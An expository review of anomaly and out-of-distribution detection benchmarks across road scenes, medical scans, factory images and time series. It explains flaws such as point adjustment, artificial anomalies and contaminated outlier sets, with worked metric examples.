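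Vu and colleagues also report cleaner evidence on pretraining, from the Eindhoven team's comparison of two small networks of the same design. The OOD score was 70.6 with DINOv2 pretraining and 47.6 with ImageNet pretraining. Extra road scenes helped less. The challenge's second track allowed up to seven driving datasets, but its best index was 62.6, well below the 77.9 of the Cityscapes-only winner. Different teams entered different models, but PixOOD offers a closer comparison. When its developers added BDD100K images to the training data for one version, that version's semantic score rose from 46.1 to 52.3 and its OOD score fell from 83.5 to 72.7.

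### Another country and another camera

ISSU tests how well detectors find unknown objects under changed conditions. Its static test has 980 images of Indian roads, and a second test has 1,140 dashcam video frames of lower image quality. Anomalies have to be on the road or within two metres of it, and include tyres, animals, barricades and piles of sand. Auto-rickshaws don't count because they are common in India. Laskar and colleagues trained each detector on either similar Indian images or the European images in Cityscapes.

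Like the obstacle track, the table covers only the road surface. The AP and FPR95 figures come from Delić and colleagues for SAFe and from Laskar and colleagues for the other methods. The learned methods, except PixOOD and SAFe, were trained with outliers.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track | India, trained on India | India, trained on Cityscapes | Indian dashcam, trained on Cityscapes |
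|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 / 0.1 | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| UNO | 93.2 / 0.2 | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 49.1 / 90.5 |
| EAM | 92.9 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 1.6 | 61.4 / 93.4 | 43.0 / 98.3 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |
| SAFe | 95.5 / 0.04 | 95.8 / 1.5 | 93.8 / 1.7 | 85.8 / 4.8 |

The two middle columns use the same test images, so the difference between them comes from the training data. The mask methods lost 20 to 34 points of AP when trained on European roads, while PixOOD and SAFe lost two points or less. PixOOD has the lowest AP of the five on the leaderboard, yet on Indian roads it beats all three mask methods after training on Cityscapes. The mask methods do even worse on the dashcam test, but that test changes both the scenes and the camera and has a larger share of dark images.

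Frozen pretrained features therefore worked well in a new country, as long as the detector was scored only on the road area. When detectors trained on Cityscapes were scored over the whole image in the static test, AP was 56.4% for RbA and 55.5% for UNO, but 32.1% for SAFe and 11.4% for PixOOD. PixOOD did particularly badly on very large objects, even when trained on Indian images. SAFe had by far the best FPR95, at 16.9%, compared with 93.0% for UNO.

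Laskar and colleagues show that UNO and RbA catch about 80% of anomalous pixels with false alarms on at most 15% of normal ones, even though UNO's FPR95 is 93%. Beyond that point the curve flattens because the networks classify some anomalous objects as known classes, and a threshold low enough to catch those objects flags nearly everything else too.

This would also severely degrade the segmentation of known classes. UNO's mean IoU on those classes was 68.1% on these images, but it dropped to 12.0% after counting the mistakes of an anomaly detector set to catch 95% of anomalies. With the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it was 65.6%.

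Rai and colleagues show that Mask2Anomaly still raises more false alarms in poor light and performs poorly in bad weather. It also misses trailers and carriages that look like cars or buses.

### From the leaderboard to a car

None of these studies ran a detector as part of a driving system or tested whether a higher-ranked detector leads to fewer collisions or fewer unnecessary stops. Delić and colleagues leave the connection to a vehicle's controls for future work. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres. SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time, and without it the car would still travel about 27 metres.

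## Competitions on medical scans, factory images and sensor records since 2019

Anomaly detectors could also help radiologists, factory inspectors and engineers who monitor machines. In these fields, detectors usually learn from normal data alone, because diseases and faults are rare and nobody can list them all in advance. Researchers have run public tests in each field since 2019, but several gave high scores to detectors that would be of little use in practice.

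### Secret anomalies in medical scans

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis challenge (MOOD) started in 2020 as part of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. It needed many kinds of anomaly, all of them secret, as Zimmerer, Full and colleagues (2022) explain in *MOOD 2020*. As with the road benchmarks, a team that knew what the anomalies were could train on them, for instance by using labelled brain tumours from another dataset.

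The organisers provided 800 MRI scans of the brain and 550 CT scans of the abdomen for training, all without apparent abnormalities. The brain scans came from healthy adults aged 22 to 35, all scanned in the same way on the same equipment. The abdominal scans came from people aged 50 or over at 15 centres. Some may have had polyps, which counted as normal because the training scans contained them too. Teams had to use the same algorithm for both parts of the body, but could train and tune it separately for each.

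As with Fishyscapes, participants never received the test images. They submitted a container (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) and got back scores for only four practice scans per dataset. Three of these contained a sphere of random brightness, and the fourth was normal. The organisers also processed all the scans in an undisclosed way so that nobody could match them with the public originals.

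Most of the test anomalies were artificial. Local anomalies affected part of a scan and included tumours, shuffled pixels and unrelated pictures, such as the gorilla that many radiologists missed in a lung-scan experiment. Global anomalies affected the whole scan and included missing slices, heavy blurring, slight deformations and some naturally occurring rare medical conditions. One task required a single score per scan. The other required a score for every pixel and used only local anomalies, whose exact positions the organisers knew because they had inserted them.

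MOOD counts a badly blurred scan as an anomaly, whereas in most image-classification benchmarks a blurred photo of a dog is still labelled as a dog. MOOD's choice is reasonable because a hospital would want to know about such a scan, but it means that a high score for whole scans partly reflects how well a detector spots technical failures.

A team from Imperial College London won both tasks with a method called foreign patch interpolation (FPI). It takes the same region from two healthy scans, $a$ and $b$, and replaces that region of the first scan with a blend of the two:

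$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b$$

The position and size of the patch and the value of $\alpha$ are random. A network then learns to find the patch and estimate $\alpha$ for each pixel. On a new scan, a high estimate suggests that something at that pixel doesn't belong. The method creates its own training anomalies, a little like the road detectors that learn from pasted objects, but it needs no outside pictures.

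Here are the average precision (AP) scores, in percent, of the six teams that described their methods. Two anonymous teams also took part.

| Team | Main approach | Scans: brain | Scans: abdomen | Pixels: brain | Pixels: abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | Finding blended patches | 96.2 | 87.4 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
| Canon | Finding synthetic anomalies, plus reconstruction | 84.5 | 87.1 | 41.6 | 28.8 |
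| Naval Marimont | Replacing unlikely parts of the scan | 87.3 | 87.4 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Tuluptceva | Reconstruction | 84.0 | 86.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| NUDT | Reconstruction | 79.2 | 87.6 | 20.1 | 23.9 |
| Saase | Linear model of healthy scans | 80.0 | 77.0 | 20.4 | 1.4 |

FPI won clearly on brain scans and on abdominal pixels. For whole abdominal scans, the best four teams were within half a point of each other, and NUDT, which came fourth overall in that task, had the highest score. The AP values for whole scans are hard to interpret because random scores would get an AP close to the share of abnormal scans, which the organisers kept secret.

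Zimmerer and colleagues compared types of anomaly on a separate set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans. Global anomalies were easier to detect than local ones. For some kinds of severe damage to the whole scan, the best detector caught 95% of cases with no false alarms, but a doctor would notice most of these at a glance. For most other types, especially local anomalies and medical conditions, a doctor would still have to read more than half of the scans to catch 95% of cases.

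The detectors located anomalies much less well in the abdomen than in the brain. In the abdomen, the median entry did much better than a constant score on only a few types of anomaly, mostly image corruptions. Each abdominal scan shows several organs and contains four times as much data as a brain scan, and the abdominal scans come from many scanners. Most teams had also developed their methods on the brain scans first. The brain results may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector would do on ordinary hospital patients, who vary far more than healthy young adults on one scanner.

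The organisers also made 100 very simple test scans by adding spheres and cubes, and compared the ranking on these with the official one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.36 for whole brain scans to 1.0 for abdominal pixels. Eight entries form 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.36 means the two rankings ordered about 19 of them the same way. FPI came first on the simple scans every time.

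Zimmerer and colleagues suggest that developers could use such simple scans to check their methods. A less encouraging explanation for the agreement is that the official test also rewards skill at finding things inserted into a scan. The two teams that located anomalies best had both trained on synthetic ones. The organisers accept that the training tasks may have happened to resemble their test anomalies, but add that the same approaches did well on natural anomalies and, in later papers, on other medical datasets.

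Results from the 2022 edition make this explanation more plausible. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes IHF (intensity histogram features), which came second in the whole-scan task without using a neural network. Its developers then reproduced the winning method and ran it on their own benchmark, which covers a wider range of differences between scans. The winner's AUROC on CT scans was only 56%, close to chance. Although a rival team chose that benchmark, and it includes covariate shifts that some users would want a detector to ignore, the result shows that first place in MOOD didn't guarantee good detection elsewhere.

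*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* also objects that MOOD includes no task beyond anomaly detection, such as outlining an organ. Methods that get their anomaly scores from a network trained for such a task therefore can't be entered, and the challenge can't test whether a detector flags the scans on which that network would make mistakes.

Teams kept training on artificial anomalies, and *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) used more plausible ones. By 2026, concern about testing such methods on artificial anomalies was common enough that a benchmark, the Advancing Anomaly Detection Dataset, had been created to address it. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* uses this dataset alongside real tumours and strokes.

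### Factory defects and the region-overlap metric

MVTec, a German machine-vision company, released the MVTec AD anomaly detection dataset in 2019. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) lists 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images with and without defects. The images cover ten kinds of object and five textures, and each category has its own detector. MVTec published the exact outline of every defect, so anyone can score a detector themselves, but they can also keep adjusting it until its test score improves.

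A common way to score the outlines is the area under the per-region overlap curve (AU-PRO). Like the component metrics of SegmentMeIfYouCan, it stops large anomalies from dominating the score. Let $C_1, \dots, C_N$ be the separate defective regions in the test images, and $P_t$ the pixels that the detector flags at threshold $t$. The per-region overlap is the average share of a region that the detector covers:

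$$\text{PRO}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|P_t \cap C_k|}{|C_k|}$$

Suppose a metal plate has a 900-pixel stain and a 100-pixel scratch, and the detector marks the whole stain but misses the scratch. It has found 90% of the defective pixels, but its per-region overlap is only 50%.

Lowering the threshold raises the overlap and also causes more false alarms. AU-PRO therefore averages the overlap over all false-alarm rates up to a limit $\lambda$, which was 30% of normal pixels in the usual version for MVTec AD:

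$$\text{AU-PRO} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^{\lambda} \text{PRO} \; d(\text{FPR})$$

A 30% limit on the false-alarm rate is high for a factory. A detector that covers every defect completely only once it also flags 5% of normal pixels has an AU-PRO of at least 25/30, or 83%, however it performs at lower false-alarm rates. If defects make up 1% of the pixels, only about 17% of the pixels it flags at that threshold are defective. With a 5% limit, the detector would have no such guaranteed minimum, so AU-PRO values with different limits aren't comparable.

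By 2025, scores on MVTec AD were close to the maximum. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) note that the leading methods often differed by less than one percentage point of AU-PRO. Randomness in training alone can produce gaps that small.

### Harder defects and different lighting

The replacement, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 images of eight new products or materials. In its creators' tests, existing methods had an average AU-PRO below 60%. MVTec publishes labels for only a small part of the test images and scores predictions for the rest on its own server.

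One of the two hidden test sets has the same lighting as the training images. The other shows the same scenes, but the organisers chose the lighting for each picture at random from four to six conditions, including the original one. In a real factory, lamps age and stray light gets in, and a detector that reacts to these changes will reject good products. Such a change in lighting is a form of covariate shift. Comparing results on the two sets gives a fairly clean measure of its effect, because the objects and defects are the same. The comparison slightly understates the effect of new lighting, since some pictures in the second set have the original lighting.

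The dataset was the main test in the 2025 challenge of the Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop at the CVPR computer vision conference. The 2024 challenge had imitated changed conditions by artificially altering images from the older MVTec AD dataset. In 2025, teams could upload only two sets of predictions a week, which limited how far they could tune their methods on the hidden images (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, *From Benchmarks to Reality*, 2025).

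Teams also had to choose a threshold themselves. The score was the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over all pixels, averaged over the eight products. A badly chosen threshold lowered a team's score, just as it would make detection worse in a factory. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, by contrast, the organisers can pick the best threshold for a detector.

| Method | F1, usual lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative loss |
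|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4.4% |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 | 8.8% |
| ASEG | 50.4 | 44.5 | 11.8% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 9.6% |
| Filter-Former | 44.4 | 39.7 | 10.7% |
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8 | 9.0 | 58.7% |
| RD++ (baseline) | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13.0% |
| RD (baseline) | 18.1 | 16.7 | 7.7% |
| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48.1% |
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.1% |

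The entries more than doubled the best baseline scores. The top two teams both worked on choosing better thresholds and cleaning up the predicted outlines, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The baselines may therefore have detected the defects despite their low F1 scores. The baseline PatchCore stores features of normal images and flags anything too far from them. SuperAD uses a similar memory with features from the pretrained DINOv2 network, and needs no training of its own. It scored 47.8%, compared with 3.7% for PatchCore. Better features and a better threshold could each explain part of that gap.

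It is less clear whether the entries were also more robust. Heckler-Kram and colleagues report a significant improvement in robustness, and the entries were clearly more robust than MSFlow or EfficientAD. But RD, a baseline that detects anomalies by comparing two networks' features, lost only 7.7% of its score when the lighting varied, and four of the five entries lost more. Those four still scored far higher than RD in both conditions, so a factory would choose them anyway. PatchCore's small relative loss means very little because its score was near zero even before the lighting varied.

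Four of the five teams built on INP-Former, an earlier detector, and several added artificial lighting changes or other variation to their training images. The five teams ranked in the same order under both conditions, whereas MSFlow fell from first to fourth among the seven baselines.

A separate track tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, using only a few normal images of each product. Some defects were logical, such as two components that each looked normal but had swapped places. Entries also beat the baselines in this track. Heckler-Kram and colleagues credit large pretrained models for much of the progress in both tracks, but warn that methods must become more efficient before factories can run them in real time.

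The next challenge, at the VAND4.0 workshop, accepted entries from 1 April to 14 May 2026. MVTec (2026) then took its MVTec AD 2 server offline while it chose the winners.

### Four faults in time-series benchmarks

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a machine's temperature recorded every minute, and an anomaly detector has to mark the moments when something is wrong. Most papers tested these detectors on a few public collections from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that recorded data from servers. Wu and Keogh (2020) examined these collections in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* and recommended abandoning all of them.

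Their most striking complaint was that the anomalies were too easy to find. They called a series trivial if a single line of basic code could separate its anomalies from everything else. For Yahoo's 367 series, they used rules of the form

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > m_k + c\,s_k + b$$

where $x_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes over a window of $k$ points. Some versions left out the absolute value or the mean. Such rules solved 316 of the series, or 86%. For 193 of them, a fixed threshold $b$ on the change from one point to the next was enough.

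The one-line rule's success shows that most of the anomalies are sudden jumps, so a complicated neural network that finds them has only shown that it can detect sudden jumps. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly was a change of many orders of magnitude. This success doesn't make the rule a good detector, because Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best $k$, $c$ and $b$ for each series separately.

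They also found that anomalies were far too common in some series. One long anomaly took up more than half of the test data in a few NASA series, and at least a third in about a dozen others. Anomalies should be rare in practice, and many detectors rely on that.

Many labels seemed to be wrong. Numenta's record of demand for New York taxis has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and a large street protest. They also attributed the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing the same day. If a detector flagged the protest and the unlabelled holidays, the benchmark would count those detections as false alarms.

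Anomalies tended to come near the end of a series because many machines run until they break, so a program that always flagged the last point would have an excellent chance of being right.

Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series, each with exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to output the most likely location, and its score is the share of series where that location is correct. Random guesses would seldom succeed, since the anomaly takes up about 0.6% of the average series.

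Wu and Keogh tried to make sure that each anomaly was real or at least believable. One series contains a patient's pulse readings from a pressure sensor, and an electrocardiogram taken at the same time confirms that the odd beat was abnormal. In another series, recorded from the right foot of someone with a limp, they replaced one step with a step from the left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could spot the replacement by eye.

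The archive provided the data for a 2021 KDD Cup contest, run alongside the KDD data-mining conference. Its format largely removes two of the faults, since every series has one anomaly and a detector can't gain from flagging large stretches. But Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real series usually have several anomalies and that most of those in the archive are artificial. Some series also contain other odd stretches that aren't labeled, so a detector that picks one is scored as wrong only because the label is missing. Liu and Paparrizos also don't think a dataset should be discarded because its anomalies are easy, since some sophisticated methods fail even on those.

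### How point adjustment rewards random alarms

Many papers also used a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to bring an engineer to the machine. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that with this rule even random scores could match the best published methods.

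The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 10% of the points in a series are anomalous, in stretches of 100 points, and an alarm goes off at random on 5% of all points. Without point adjustment, its recall is 5% and its precision is 10%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 + 0.05} \approx 0.07$$

The chance that the alarm misses all 100 points of a stretch is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. It therefore hits 99.4% of the stretches, and point adjustment raises its recall to 99.4%. False alarms still count one by one. They make up 5% of the normal points, or 4.5% of the series, while the detected anomalies now make up 9.94% of it. So the precision is 9.94 / (9.94 + 4.5), or 69%, and

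$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.69 \times 0.994}{0.69 + 0.994} \approx 0.81$$

Researchers often report the F1 at the best threshold, which raises the random alarm's score further. At a rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, its F1 is about 0.86.

The effect depends heavily on the length of the anomalies. If the stretches were only ten points long, the 5% alarm would hit 40% of them and get an F1 of 0.43. For SWaT, a set of records from a water-treatment plant under simulated attack, the dataset tables in *The Elephant in the Room* give an average stretch of about 1,094 points, with 12.7% of points anomalous. If every stretch had that length, an alarm that went off at random on one point in 200 would have an adjusted F1 of 0.98. The real stretches vary in length, so the true figure would be lower. Yahoo's anomalies average 2.5 points, so point adjustment makes little difference there.

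Kim and colleagues proposed a simple way to reduce the problem, a rule called PA%K that adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged more than K percent of it. With K at 20, the random alarm would almost never qualify because it flags about five points in each stretch of 100, so its F1 would return to 0.07.

Another option is to count each stretch as one event. The 10,000-point series in the same example would then have ten events and about 450 false alarms. If each false alarm still counts separately, the F1 is about 0.04. One alarm per anomaly is still enough under this method, but a single chance detection no longer outweighs a hundred false alarms.

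### Metrics that tolerate a small delay

Ordinary point-by-point scores heavily penalize a detector that raises the alarm slightly early or late, even though it may be just as useful and labels are seldom exact. Liu and Paparrizos therefore recommend VUS-PR, a metric that surrounds each anomaly with a buffer in which alarms earn partial credit. It computes the area under the precision-recall curve for a range of buffer widths and averages the results.

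They tried ten metrics on a made-up series. These are some of their results for random scores and for an alarm that comes just before the anomaly (a perfect detector gets 1 on every metric).

| Metric | Random scores | Alarm just before the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Event-based F1 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.72 | 0.54 |
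| VUS-PR | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Affiliation F1 measures the distance in time between alarms and anomalies. All twelve non-random predictions in the test scored at least 0.93, so the metric hardly distinguished good from bad. VUS-ROC applies the same buffers as VUS-PR, but to the ROC curve, and was higher for random scores than for the near miss.

Liu and Paparrizos also compared random scores with 32 real detectors. Under point-adjusted F1, the random scores ranked 26th, ahead of several detectors but well behind the best. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) repeats a stronger, earlier finding that random guesses can beat leading models under some settings. The two results can both be true because the size of the effect depends on the data.

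In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random guessing could still score well on the newer metrics, using the UCR archive and five older collections. A random detector made $N$ attempts on each series, and the best was kept. An attempt succeeded if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score.

With one attempt, the random detector succeeded on at most 11% of the series in any collection under affiliation F1, 5% under the ROC metrics, and 2% under PA%K and the precision-recall metrics, which include VUS-PR. Its success rate under affiliation F1 was above 25% with three attempts and reached 98% with 41. Under the ROC metrics, the rate passed 25% at around ten attempts. It barely changed under PA%K and the precision-recall metrics, except on the Numenta data with many attempts.

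Researchers can easily make the mistake of training a detector with several random seeds and publishing only the best result, though the gain should be smaller with a real detector. Competitions can limit this by restricting submissions, as MVTec does by allowing two uploads a week. In 2020, MOOD went further by counting only each team's latest submission and withholding test scores during the contest.

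### TSB-AD and its new ranking

Liu and Paparrizos used VUS-PR to rank 40 detectors on a new benchmark, TSB-AD, which has 1,070 time series from 40 datasets. Of these, 870 series record a single quantity and 200 record several, such as readings from many sensors on one machine. Four people checked the series and removed those with obvious faults. TSB-AD keeps 259 of Yahoo's 367 series, although Wu and Keogh had advised abandoning the old collections completely. It also keeps 228 of the 250 series in the UCR archive. The evaluation uses only a sample from these two sources so that they don't dominate the results.

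Liu and Paparrizos used existing detectors to help judge whether the labels were good. They also turned some multi-sensor records into single series, and kept only the series on which at least one existing detector scored relatively well. This selection removes unusable labels, but it may also remove real anomalies that only a new kind of detector could find.

Simple statistical methods did best on series with one variable. They took the top three places, with Sub-PCA first, KShapeAD second and POLY third, and more than half of the top 12. Sub-PCA summarises short windows of the series by a few main patterns and flags windows that don't fit them. Neural networks did better on series with several variables, where the top three were PCA and two networks, CNN and OmniAnomaly. On these series, simple networks generally did better than the more elaborate transformers.

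This ranking supports Wu and Keogh's suspicion that much of the progress reported for deep learning was an illusion. The comparison was fairly careful, since each detector could use the settings that worked best on a separate tuning set. But the ranking averages results over very different series, and the order changes with the type of anomaly. TimesFM and Chronos, large models pretrained to forecast time series, came first and third on anomalies that last a single point. The statistical methods Sub-KNN and POLY did best on longer anomalies.

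Liu and Paparrizos attribute this to how the forecasting models work. The models predict each value from a limited number of recent ones and flag it if the prediction is wrong. Once an anomaly has lasted for a while, the recent values are anomalous too, so the model no longer has normal values to predict from and its scores become noisy. Point adjustment would hide this failure, because it counts the whole anomaly as detected if any point in it scores high.

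Some pretrained models may also have an unfair advantage. MOMENT placed fifth with extra training and sixth without it on single measurements, but its pretraining data included anomaly detection datasets. Later work has started to use TSB-AD, including *PaAno* (2026), which drops point adjustment entirely.

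## 2020 to 2024: faulty test images are found and replaced

Many of the images researchers used as outliers for classifiers were also faulty. Some contained artifacts from bad processing that detectors could use to identify them, as did the pasted objects in Fishyscapes. Others showed classes the classifier was trained to recognize, so a detector that correctly accepted them was scored as wrong.

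### Noise from faulty resizing

Liang and colleagues shrank LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures to the size of CIFAR-10 images to test ODIN, and their files became popular test sets. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in these pictures. To show how much this gave away, they built a detector that only measures how rough an image is. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called the total variation, and compares the result with the average over the $N$ training images:

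$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \Big|\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{TV}(x_n)\Big|$$

A row of pixels with the values 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a total variation of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If noise changes the values to 10, 16, 9 and 15, the total variation is 36 + 49 + 36 = 121.

Tack and colleagues also made replacement sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Rotation prediction trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and treats bad predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar image. CSI, Tack and colleagues' own method, trains a network to tell each image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

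| Detector | LSUN, old | LSUN, replaced | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Softmax of an ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

The smoothness score beat a trained classifier's softmax on the old images but was no better than chance on the new ones. The noise also helped some detectors more than others. On LSUN, switching to the new images lowered rotation prediction's score by 11.5 points and the softmax's by only 3.2. On ImageNet, the switch reversed the ranking of the two. The LSUN comparison is fairer because both versions show the same ten kinds of scene, while the old and new ImageNet images come from different sets of classes.

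Resizing doesn't explain all of Ahmed and Courville's results, since their crude pixel model also did very well on Tiny ImageNet pictures that had only been cropped. Later, *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared detectors on LSUN pictures shrunk by four different methods, a simple way to check that a good score doesn't depend on any one method.

### Known classes among the outliers

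Ahmed and Courville had also noticed that some Tiny ImageNet pictures show CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted these images and moved them to the normal side of the test. They first relabelled whole classes, such as Chihuahuas and Persian cats, then searched the remaining pictures for CIFAR-10 objects that the labels didn't mention.

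| Outlier set | Test images | Showing a CIFAR-10 class | Showing a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

The images of textures and house numbers were all treated as real outliers. Almost no LSUN images show CIFAR-10 classes, but nearly a quarter show CIFAR-100 classes, so whether an outlier set is clean depends on which classes the classifier was trained on.

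Yang and colleagues then tested three published detectors before and after the change, with CIFAR-10 as the normal images and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. "Missed" is the share of outliers a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of normal images. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers.

| Detector | Missed, before | Missed, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
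| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

The share of missed outliers rose from almost zero to more than half, and the ranking of detectors by that measure reversed. Yang and colleagues concluded that the detectors had been responding to small technical differences between the two collections and ignoring what the pictures showed.

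A simple calculation supports this. A detector that separated the two collections perfectly but ignored their content would treat the 1,207 relabelled images like outliers. To accept 95% of the 11,207 normal images, it would have to accept all 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 647 of the relabelled ones. That is 54% of the relabelled images, so it would also accept about 54% of the real outliers. The results for ODIN and the energy score were both close to this figure.

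The same detector would have an AUROC of about 95%, though, and the real detectors fell to around 89% or 90%, so something other than the labels had probably changed. According to *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, the new benchmark also removed resizing artefacts, which could account for the rest of the drop.

Images of known classes hidden among the outliers also cause problems in training. When Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet's training images for outlier exposure, the classifier learned to give low-confidence predictions for real cats and dogs, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. To fix this, they group all the training images by their features. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one labelled class, they treat the unlabelled images in that group as members of the class. Together with an extra training task based on the groups, this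 reduced the average share of missed outliers from 50.5% to 36.2% and raised accuracy to 92.9%. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such grouping still sorts many images incorrectly, and they instead discard images for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

### How contamination changes a score

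Most benchmarks left the known objects among the outliers. Let $c$ be the share of "outliers" that really show a known class, and $A$ the detector's AUROC on the genuine outliers. If the detector scores the contaminated images just like other normal images, it ranks them above a random normal image half the time. The measured AUROC is then

$$M = (1-c)\,A + 0.5\,c$$

With $c$ = 0.5, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% has a measured AUROC of 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725, or 72.5%. A perfect detector would score 75%, and no detector that recognises the known objects can score higher.

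If all detectors handled the contaminated images this way, the errors would shrink the gaps between them but leave the ranking alone. Real detectors differ, because the known object may be small, half hidden or in the background. Let $B$ be the probability that a contaminated image gets a more anomalous score than a random normal image. Then

$$M = (1-c)\,A + c\,B$$

A detector that wrongly flags known objects has a high $B$, which raises its benchmark score. Suppose one detector has $A$ = 95% and $B$ = 50%, and a weaker one has $A$ = 88% but $B$ = 80%, because it often fails to recognise objects in the background. With half the outliers contaminated, the weaker detector scores 84% and the stronger one 72.5%. Even with a fifth contaminated, the weaker detector scores slightly higher, at 86.4% to 86%.

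### The audit of ImageNet's outlier sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured $c$ for the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. They checked 400 random images from each set for any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases. The last two columns show the results of applying the first formula to their rates.

| Outlier set | Images showing a known class | A true AUROC of 95% appears as | Highest possible AUROC |
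|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 68% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 69% | 72% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 71% | 73% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 76% | 79% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 78% | 81% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 81% | 84% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% | 83% | 87% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 83% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 86% | 90% |
| Textures, four classes removed | 20.0% | 86% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 93% | 98% |
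| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 94% | 99% |

Some test sets included whole classes that overlapped with ImageNet classes. Places includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other images belonged to new classes but also showed something from an ImageNet class. Photographs of table knives often show plates, and many of the "striped" textures are zebras. Removing overlapping classes by name misses these images, so Textures was still 20% contaminated after other researchers had removed four classes.

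In two of the audit's examples, a vision transformer (ViT) confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and oranges behind a flying fox. ResNet-50, a weaker network, missed the pole and mistook the flying fox picture for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence. The test counted both of the ViT's answers as mistakes and both of ResNet-50's as correct.

The flying fox also shows how strict the audit was. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image an outlier only if it contains no known object, even in the background. Someone sorting wildlife photographs might well want a detector to flag the flying fox, whatever is behind it. A looser definition would give lower contamination rates. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which ImageNet and Places365 classes are similar enough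 to count as known, and found that the detectors' measured performance depended on the rule.

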